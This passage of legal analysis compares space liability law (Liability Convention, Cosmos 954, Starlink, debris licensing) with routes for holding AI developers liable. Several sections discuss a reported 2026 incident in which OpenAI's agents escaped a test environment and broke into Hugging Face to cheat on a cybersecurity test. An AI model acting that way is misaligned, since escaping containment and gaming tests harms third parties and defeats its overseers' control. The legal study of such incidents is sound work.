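The 1972 Liability Convention turned Article VII into detailed rules. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. If the object causes damage in space, such as to another state's satellite, the launching state is liable only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. The difference is reasonable because people on the ground have not chosen the risk and can do little to avoid a falling satellite, while satellite operators have accepted the dangers of space.

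The convention also makes it harder for states to avoid liability by blaming one another. If one government pays a second to launch its satellite from a third country's territory, all three are launching states, and the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. A launching state is relieved of absolute liability to the extent that the claimant state or the people it represents caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

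However, the convention covers only death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. It does not protect the launching state's own nationals. Governments present claims through diplomatic channels, and if they cannot agree within a year, either can ask for a three-member claims commission. The commission's award is binding only if both sides agreed to that; otherwise it is a recommendation.

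### Cosmos 954

The convention's main test came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Later on the day of the break-up, the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that there should be no sizeable hazard. In its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada reported that all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally. Canada also complained that the Soviet Union gave no warning of the re-entry and was slow to answer urgent questions about the reactor.

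The search and clean-up lasted until October 1978 and cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that the claim covered only the additional costs of the operation, not what Canada would have paid for its personnel and equipment anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without expressly admitting liability.

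Canada relied on the convention and on general principles of law. It argued that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle under Article 38 of the ICJ's Statute, because states had accepted it in many agreements. It also argued that the satellite violated its sovereignty simply by entering Canadian airspace. The settlement resolved neither point. Schwartz and Berlin thought the claim based on entry alone was extremely weak and that the convention excluded it. If it did, a detailed AI treaty could also exclude some claims that states might now base on general law, unless it expressly preserved them.

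Absolute liability helped Canada considerably, since Canada did not have to find out why the satellite had failed. It could also easily identify the responsible state, because the Soviet Union had reported the launch to the UN, one fragment carried Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted the debris was theirs. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers may leave no comparable evidence of who is responsible.

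The rule also influenced the United States in 1979, when its Skylab space station was about to fall. NASA's chief lawyer said before the re-entry that the United States would pay for any damage. Pieces landed in Australia, but nobody reported injury or property damage, and Australia made no claim.

### China's complaint about Starlink

The first prominent dispute about a private company's satellites and a crewed space station began in December 2021, when China told the UN that its station had twice moved to avoid satellites belonging to Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceNews (2021) reports that the encounters were on 1 July and 21 October 2021, with three astronauts on board each time. An astronomer who checked American tracking data found that the second satellite appeared to have passed within three kilometres of the station. China asked the Secretary-General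 to remind states that Article VI makes them responsible for private activities in space.

In January 2022 the United States replied that neither encounter involved a significant probability of collision. It also said it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact the American authorities or the satellites' operators before the complaint, according to Breaking Defense's *US rejects charge that Starlink satellites endangered China's space station*. China's foreign ministry answered that the United States could not set the threshold for an emergency by itself, according to Space Daily's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022).

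The United States did not try to disown SpaceX, and its reply, as circulated by the United Nations, describes the Starlinks as American spacecraft. In the Colonial Pipeline case, by contrast, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved. Article VI had settled whose satellites they were, but the two governments had no agreed rule on how close was too close. Operators calculated the risk in different ways, and the UN space office had no official role in settling the dispute. Even when a state is responsible for a company, another state can complain of a breach only if the responsible state has broken a rule.

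### Anti-satellite tests and debris

The treaty's general terms failed more seriously when governments blew up satellites. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The International Space Station later had to dodge some of them. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, and the debris again threatened the station. There is no public record of either country holding Article IX consultations first. The United States and India have also destroyed their own satellites.

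No article of the Outer Space Treaty clearly prohibits these tests. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it does not ban missiles that carry a conventional warhead or no warhead. A lawyer could argue that creating thousands of fragments shows no "due regard" for others and that consultation was required, but China or Russia could reply that it did not have to consult because it expected no harmful interference. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for an end to destructive tests of this kind. The resolution is not binding, and China and Russia voted against it.

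The Liability Convention is not much help with debris in orbit either. A victim would have to trace a small fragment to its launching state and then prove fault, which the convention does not define. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American satellite owned by the company Iridium. Russia could argue that no rule had required it to remove the dead satellite, and that Iridium could have moved its own. Neither government made a public claim under the convention.

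### From voluntary guidelines to licence conditions

States made more progress on debris through soft law. In 2002 a committee of national space agencies issued technical guidelines, which treated 25 years as a reasonable limit for a satellite to remain in low orbit after its mission. The UN's space committee adopted more general guidelines in 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed them. These voluntary guidelines recommend against deliberately destroying satellites in ways that create long-lived debris. Russia destroyed a satellite this way in 2021, but national regulators could make other parts of the guidance binding on companies.

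In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has more influence over private satellites than any other regulator, because they need its permission to use radio frequencies. Preventing debris is outside its main job, but in 2004 the FCC decided that its communications statute gave it enough authority to regulate it, according to The Space Review. The FCC adopted debris rules that year and updated them in 2020 (Federal Register, 2020).

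In 2022 the FCC replaced the 25-year guideline with a firm limit for satellites in low orbit (SatNews, 2022). They must now leave orbit as soon as practicable and within five years of finishing their mission. The rule took effect in 2024 (FCC, 2024).

DISH, an American satellite television company, received the first penalty in October 2023. In 2012 the FCC had approved DISH's plan for retiring its EchoStar-7 satellite, which orbited far above the region that the five-year rule covers. DISH promised to raise the satellite 300 kilometres above its working orbit, out of the way of other satellites. In February 2022 the company found that the satellite had very little fuel left, and it raised the satellite only about 122 kilometres. The FCC (2023) announced that DISH had admitted liability and agreed to pay $150,000 and follow a compliance plan.

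This was a very small sum for a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue, but the FCC did not have to prove that the satellite had hit anything or argue about the meaning of "due regard". DISH had written the plan itself, and the plan became enforceable once the FCC made it a term of the licence. A government could similarly require an AI developer to submit a safety plan and penalise it for breaking the plan, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

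A system that depends on national regulators is only as strict as they are. In 2023, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, proposed a rule requiring companies to remove the upper stages of their rockets from orbit within 25 years. ProPublica reports an estimate that about half of all launches leave the upper stage in orbit. The FAA withdrew the proposal in January 2026 to further study the costs and its own legal authority, according to its *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026). These rocket parts also put other countries' satellites at risk, but the voluntary guidelines give those countries' governments no right to insist on the rule.

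In July 2026 the FCC adopted an order replacing its satellite licensing rules. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) describes a "default to yes" approach, under which the agency presumes that an application is acceptable if it meets clear criteria. The FCC can conditionally approve a system before the operator completes its debris plan, but according to Perry and Goel's *Ground Control to Major Reform* (2026), the operator may not launch until the FCC has approved the plan. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer begin work but forbid release until the safety plan was ready. This would work better for dangers that arise on release than for those that arise during training or testing.

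### A version of Article VI for AI

A rule like Article VI would make some claims about AI much simpler. If a developer in State A ran an agent that shut down State B's power grid, the developer's act would count as A's own. B would only have to show that the act broke a rule binding on states, and shutting down the grid very likely would. B would not have to prove that A's government controlled the developer, supervised it badly or knew about the attack.

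It would be harder to decide which state is responsible for AI, since a model is often trained and used in several countries. Space lawyers already face this problem on a smaller scale. McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* asks whether Article VI could make a software developer's home state responsible when AI causes damage in space. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, examines how autonomous decisions strain the Liability Convention. The Convention's fault standard is hard to apply when a satellite manoeuvres autonomously, because the relevant mistake may have occurred years earlier in training. Just as space law allows for several launching states, an AI treaty could make the countries of the developer and the operator jointly liable and let them divide the compensation between them.

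Political conditions are also less favourable now than in the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union each had reasons to fear the other's nuclear weapons in orbit, and there was almost no commercial space industry to lose money from the rules. Other countries could see a rocket launch and track the satellite. Large AI data centres are visible too, but outside observers cannot see what a company is training in them, and a stolen model fits on portable storage. Many companies already build and sell AI, and a similar treaty would make their governments responsible for an industry whose risks they don't fully understand. The United States would take on more of this responsibility than most countries, which gives it a strong reason to refuse.

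The most detailed AI treaty drafts since 2025 mainly follow a different model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* compares its proposed agreement to agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. States would monitor large training runs and prohibit those above a certain size. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would require each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within its jurisdiction. A more limited proposal from 2025, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, would make states ultimately responsible for enforcement, including pausing model development where necessary, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

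The superintelligence drafts share Article VI's idea that each government is responsible to the others for controlling private developers. But Article VI lets a state authorise almost any peaceful activity if it supervises the company, while the drafts would ban the most ambitious AI projects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A ban would also mean giving up some useful AI, and inspections could expose commercial or military secrets. A licensing rule modelled on Article VI would ask less of governments and might be easier to negotiate, but it would protect people less if the licensing state were careless.

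Full attribution could also have unwelcome side effects. Gutzman argues that a company providing space services to a country at war risks having its home state treated as a party to the war, because space law attributes private acts to the state. AI companies sell their models to armed forces, so a similar rule could expose their governments to the same risk. Attribution may also let companies influence the law. Nelson cites the legal scholar M.J. Durkee, who argues that when a space company publicly asserts a legal rule and its government stays silent, the company's conduct can count towards customary international law. If that applied to AI, a few developers could help shape the rules meant to restrain them.

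A narrower rule would copy only the duty of authorisation and continuing supervision, and apply it to the companies training the most capable models. Governments would not be responsible for every chatbot, and other states would have a clear ground for complaint if a government had no licensing system. But "continuing supervision" is open to interpretation. States would still need to agree on what regulators must check, or they could argue about AI safety as China and the United States argued about the distance between satellites.

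## How general law reaches AI companies

The Martens Clause, due diligence and precaution bind states, so general law applies to AI developers mainly through national regulators and courts. Some of the law they apply is as open to interpretation as those principles, especially negligence, which depends on whether someone took reasonable care.

The table lists six ways general law can reach a developer or its staff. Most have produced little so far. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that build the models.

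| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Results so far against AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and licensing | A regulator | Breach of a statute or licence | Fines under data protection law |
| Negligence | The injured person or company | Duty, breach, causation and damage | Settlement of several chatbot suits |
| Product liability | The injured person | A defect that caused the harm | A favourable preliminary ruling, then a settlement |
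| Computer-misuse law | A prosecutor, sometimes the victim | Intentional access without permission | No charges over the 2026 intrusions by mid-October |
| Human rights due diligence | Anyone with a legitimate interest, through a complaint | An inadequate process for preventing harm | No binding judgment |
| Complicity in war crimes | An international or national prosecutor | Deliberate or knowing help with a crime | No known case |

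### Regulation and licensing

A state that has a duty to other states or people to prevent harm can pass that duty on to companies on its territory by regulating them. The regulator then only has to show that a company broke a rule. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission penalised DISH over a satellite even though it had not hit anything.

Existing laws sometimes give regulators enough power to act against AI companies. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for building a facial recognition database from photographs of people who had not agreed to it. The company replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable, so a regulator that wins a case may still not collect the fine.

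Laws written for AI can be narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, these are incidents with more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore probably had no legal duty to disclose the break-in.

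State officials have turned to consumer protection law instead. Alabama, Montana and 15 other states have demanded information from OpenAI about whether its practices broke their statutes, and California has separately done the same. Legislators wrote those statutes to catch companies that cheat their customers, but Hugging Face's complaint is that OpenAI lost control of its software.

### Negligence and the Hand test

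Negligence is part of tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs, whether or not they are crimes. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes it as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. It covers new technology automatically because it applies to every activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. A victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage.

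Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told MIT Technology Review that there were plausible grounds for a negligence claim over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI arguably should have used a stronger test environment and monitored its agents more closely. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, a delay that would help prove poor monitoring.

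Duty and damage could be harder to establish. American courts readily compensate injury to people and property, but they recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If an agent copies test answers from a server, the victim's only loss may be the cost of investigating. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases, including most hacking, where an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

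California has barred AI developers from defending civil suits by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Whether a developer breached its duty depends on how much care was reasonable. American judges sometimes decide this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo of flour while nobody was aboard to raise the alarm. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B < P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P should be how much the precaution reduces the probability.

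Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer tests hacking agents on computers with internet access. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent will escape and do $50 million of damage to other companies. Disconnecting the computers and paying staff to watch the tests would cost $2 million a year and reduce the chance to 1 per cent. These precautions would prevent an expected loss of $4.5 million a year (9 per cent of $50 million), which is more than they cost, so the developer is careless if it doesn't take them.

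A further measure might cost $1 million a year and reduce the remaining chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would prevent an expected loss of only $250,000, so the developer may leave it out. If an agent then escapes, the victim bears the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders.

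The Hand test and due diligence both require more care as the danger grows. The Hand test is more exact, but its exactness depends on figures that the two sides would dispute. Judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonable person would have done.

No developer appears to have lost a negligence trial over an autonomous intrusion. Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited a lack of resources and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead.

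### Harms too large to compensate

In theory, the Hand test also works for a catastrophe. Suppose the same tests carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a stronger containment system would halve that chance for $20 million a year. The system would reduce the expected loss by $50 million a year, so a careful developer would buy it.

The developer, however, would save money by being careless and not using the containment system. If it has $50 billion to pay claims, a trillion-dollar disaster would bankrupt it and leave the other $950 billion unpaid. The system therefore reduces its expected payments by only $2.5 million a year (a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $50 billion), far less than the system costs. If a disaster killed everyone, the developer would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue.

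In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed addressing this problem with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He would also require liability insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and add punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), published in October after the summer's break-ins, proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

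Strict liability already applies to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro wants courts to treat advanced AI the same way because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would apply strict liability to catastrophes. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, the security chief of a software company compares an AI developer to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. Under traditional common law, the owner is generally liable even if the cage was locked, so the comparison supports strict liability better than negligence.

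Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that if an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the company should also pay punitive damages for the risk it created. In the example, the expected loss from the disaster is $100 million a year. If a smaller incident that exposes the same weakness has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, damages of $10 billion per incident, which the developer could afford, would make its expected payment $100 million a year too. A containment system that halved the chance of both events would then save the developer $50 million a year, so it would have a reason to spend the $20 million on the system.

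This solution is ingenious but hard to put into practice. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. American courts also limit punitive damages. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $10 billion for an incident that did $1 million of damage would be 10,000 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an early statement of the proposal, names the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main defects in current law.

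Weil also concedes that companies might learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. That condition helps, but the proposal still cannot deter a disaster that comes without an earlier incident.

A more immediate problem with compulsory insurance is that it would amount to a ban if no insurer sold the cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

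*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours making developers alone liable without fault, up to a cap, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The cap would make the risk easier to insure but leave victims of the worst disasters without full compensation. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue supports liability without fault for some physical harm, depending on who can reduce the risk and insure what remains. He would exclude losses from financial advice, because an AI adviser cannot control the market.

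The objections to strict liability go beyond insurance. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could restrict open-source AI and push developers to enter their customers' businesses. The second effect seems plausible because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to do the work itself.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could also discourage developers from releasing useful models, because the public receives much of the benefit while the developer pays for all the harm. He prefers negligence with an easier standard of proof, so that a jury could find a developer careless from a model's clear malfunction alone. But he concedes that any liability has a perverse effect, since a developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may be producing evidence against itself.

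In 2024 Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung described tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) disagreed, arguing that liability deals directly with the main problem. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) answered Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who considers it premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. Frazier's objection is rather weak against negligence, because courts have always worked out what reasonable care means one case at a time. The gap-filler view is more convincing for catastrophes, because a safety rule can require containment before the first incident, while a court has to wait for one.

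### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. Applying this rule to AI raises the question of whether an AI model is a product.

The leading American case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot from the company Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

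Families have brought similar suits against OpenAI, but Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes a state bill that would apply product liability to AI models. In China, a Hangzhou court treated AI output as a service and found a developer not liable for false statements, according to *Legal and Accountability Voids*.

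American victims may gain less than they expect if courts treat AI as a product. Most complaints about AI models concern their design, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998 influential guidance for judges has based the test for design defects on weighing risks against benefits, which is close to negligence.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so nobody has yet won a case under it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant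 shows that a defect is likely.

A company can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can remove this defence for some products. A developer might argue that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict, but this argument would weaken with each published incident of the same kind.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. They can claim for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. The directive also applies only to products on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test.

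In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules and a debate about who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm before its commercial release.

Older law on false statements has been more successful against a developer. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries its AI adds to search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the judges rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. That reasoning applies better to a company that publishes its model's output than to one whose agent escapes from a test.

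### Computer misuse without a human intruder

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims with sufficient losses can sue. The act covers people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission, but in the intrusions of 2026 no employee seems to have wanted the agents to enter anyone's system. Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the Justice Department, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to the company.

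Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that prosecutors had not charged OpenAI by 13 October. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that his agency would focus on people who create models to commit crimes.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that a court convicted Robert Morris, a student, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after his self-copying program accidentally disabled much of the early internet in 1988. Some people ask why developers should fare better than he did. The difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. In 1991 an appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

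On 4 August 2026, an appeal court in California ruled in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, a company whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges regarded the user, not Perplexity, as accessing Amazon's computers. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, they also held that the agent is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot itself break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The ruling concerned a temporary order, and the case can continue.

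In an internal test, the developer's own staff set the task, so the same reasoning might make the developer the one who accessed the outside computer. But the judges were discussing an assistant that "cannot operate wholly independently", not an agent that finds its own way out of a test (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). Even if the developer did access the computer, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer did so intentionally.

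Repeated incidents could change this. If a developer ran a test again knowing that its agents were practically certain to break into outside systems, a prosecutor could argue that it intended the result. Running the test knowing only that a break-in might happen would be reckless, and the act punishes reckless damage to computers only after intentional access. Other countries often have the same gap, since the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to punish hacking only when it is intentional.

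Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the act to "AI agent operators", according to Mills. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for offences that require no proof of intent, by analogy with the rules for chemical companies that pollute rivers. That approach seems reasonable for fining a company, but it would be much harsher to imprison an engineer who had taken every sensible precaution.

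### Human rights due diligence

Human rights due diligence is a company's process for finding and reducing the harm it does to people. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should assess their effects on people, act on the findings, check the results and report on them. The principles are soft law, but they apply wherever a company operates, even if the local government does not enforce human rights.

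What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A developer that trains a model on stolen medical records causes a breach of privacy and should stop. One that adapts a surveillance system for a police force it knows is abusive may contribute to the abuse. If a customer misuses a general model against the developer's rules, the developer may only be linked to the harm, but it should still use its influence, for instance by threatening to withdraw access.

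The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has similar guidelines for multinational companies. It published detailed guidance on due diligence in 2018 and updated the guidelines in 2023 to cover the development, sale and use of technology. Each participating government runs a national contact point, where people and organisations can complain about a company. The contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions but cannot order compensation.

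Privacy International and other groups used this procedure to accuse the British company Gamma of supplying Bahrain with software for spying on activists. In 2015 the British contact point published its finding that Gamma had no human rights policy and had not carried out proper due diligence. It could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, and the activists received no compensation through the procedure.

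The EU tried to make this kind of diligence compulsory in its 2024 directive on corporate sustainability due diligence, then greatly reduced the directive in early 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. They must comply from July 2029. National authorities will be able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The amendments removed the EU-wide rule on compensating victims, who will have to rely on national law.

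The largest AI developers could exceed the foreign turnover threshold. The directive would then cover their own operations and their suppliers, but generally not what customers do with their products. It might apply if an agent exposed patients' records during a developer's internal test, but probably not if a customer used the finished model for fraud.

Soft law of this kind can also influence a court's view of reasonable care. In 2021 a Dutch court used the UN Guiding Principles to interpret the general duty of care in Dutch law and ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 but accepted that Shell has a duty of care to limit emissions. Someone suing an AI developer in the Netherlands could try the same argument.

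### Suppliers of targeting systems

Companies that sell AI for choosing military targets face a more serious risk, because their staff could become accomplices to war crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lets the court try people but not companies. The court can generally try a crime only if it took place on a member state's territory or a member state's national committed it. Victims can send information to the prosecutor but cannot start a case themselves.

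The prosecutor would first have to prove that someone committed a war crime. A mistaken attack on civilians is not enough, since war crimes usually require intent. Article 25 of the statute then offers two main ways to hold the supplier liable. The first covers an accomplice who provides the means for a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, but an executive who only wanted to sell software could deny having that purpose. The second covers a person who contributes to a crime by a group with a common criminal purpose, and it requires only that the person knew the group intended the crime. But it would be hard to prove that an army shares such a purpose if it mostly attacks lawful targets.

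National courts have convicted suppliers. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two German businessmen to death for supplying Auschwitz with the poison gas Zyklon B, knowing that the SS used it to kill people. A Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat in 2005 for selling Iraq the chemicals for mustard gas. Unlike these chemicals, a targeting system can be used lawfully by an army every day, so its supplier is less likely to know that any particular use will be criminal.

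That defence weakens if the supplier stays involved. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) points out that many military AI products need the company to constantly monitor and update them during use, and that some armies will depend on its advice. A company that kept improving a system after its own records showed soldiers deliberately using it against civilians could hardly claim ignorance. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) considers whether suppliers could be liable under the statute, but no court is known to have convicted a supplier over an AI targeting system.

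### When a safety policy becomes the standard

Many of these claims depend on what a careful developer would have done, and the leading developers have published safety policies that set out their own views on this. In an American negligence case, a plaintiff can usually show the jury that a company ignored its own rules. The rules are evidence of what the company thought necessary and feasible, but breaking them does not by itself prove negligence. If it did, a company with a demanding policy would face more liability than one with no policy.

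Following the policy is not a complete defence either. In 1932 Judge Hand decided a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. He held the owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, writing that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available precautions. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with weak containment could not defend itself by showing that other developers' containment was equally weak.

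Ramakrishnan suggests giving a developer's own specifications more weight. One version of his malfunction rule would let a jury infer carelessness if a model acted against the developer's specific intentions for its behaviour. Anthropic, for example, has published a long document setting out its intentions for how its Claude models should behave. To keep developers from avoiding the rule by publishing nothing, the rule would also cover intentions that a careful developer ought to have had.

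A false promise can be unlawful even if nobody is harmed. If a company advertises that it tests every model in a sealed environment but does not, a consumer protection agency could treat the claim as deceptive. An honest statement that the company aims to test its models carefully would be much harder to challenge, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording.

California has gone further by making published policies legally binding. Since January 2026, its largest developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but victims cannot sue under this provision. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can make compliance easier by writing weak ones. Outsiders also have few ways to check compliance. Of the state laws that *Media Monitor* discusses, only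 Illinois's requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

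## Proving a breach and obtaining a remedy

Suppose a company in State A runs an AI agent that shuts down State B's power grid. For the ICJ to order A to pay for the damage, B would have to show that A itself broke a rule and that the breach caused the blackout. B would also need A's consent to the court's jurisdiction, and most claims of this kind would probably fail for lack of it.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

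The International Law Commission set out the usual tests for attributing conduct to a state in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, many of which reflect customary international law. A state is responsible for its ministries, armed forces and other organs, even when officials exceed their instructions. It is also responsible for a company that exercises governmental powers under national law, for example by running a prison. Any other company's act counts as the state's only if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own.

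The ICJ interprets control narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for their abuses, because it had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. By that standard, a government is not responsible for a developer's intrusions merely because it funds the company or buys its models. It would be responsible if its intelligence agency had told the developer to break into a particular network. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty removes the need to prove control, but only for activities in space.

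Attribution is simple if A's own armed forces run the agent. It is less clear whether A can defend itself by showing that nobody intended the intrusion. Tsvetelina van Benthem raises this problem in *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), with the example of a defensive AI system that interferes with another state's sovereignty without its operators' knowledge. The 2001 Articles contain no general requirement of intent, so the answer depends on the rule A is accused of breaking.

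B does not have to attribute the company's conduct to A if it brings a due diligence claim over A's own failure to supervise the company. This distinction mattered in the ICJ's 2005 judgment against Uganda, whose troops had invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda occupied the district of Ituri, so it had a duty to restrain rebel groups there, even if they acted on their own account, and it was responsible for failing to do so. Elsewhere in the Congo, it neither controlled the rebels nor breached a duty of vigilance over them, so it owed no reparation for their acts unless its support for a particular group had directly caused the damage.

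B still has to prove that A was careless, and most of the evidence is in A. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ let the United Kingdom rely on inferences because it could not investigate freely on Albanian territory. But judges do not presume that missing evidence would have helped the claimant. When the United Kingdom refused to produce its own naval orders, citing secrecy, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. A could similarly withhold a developer's test results on grounds of national security.

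### Causation when a state failed to prevent harm

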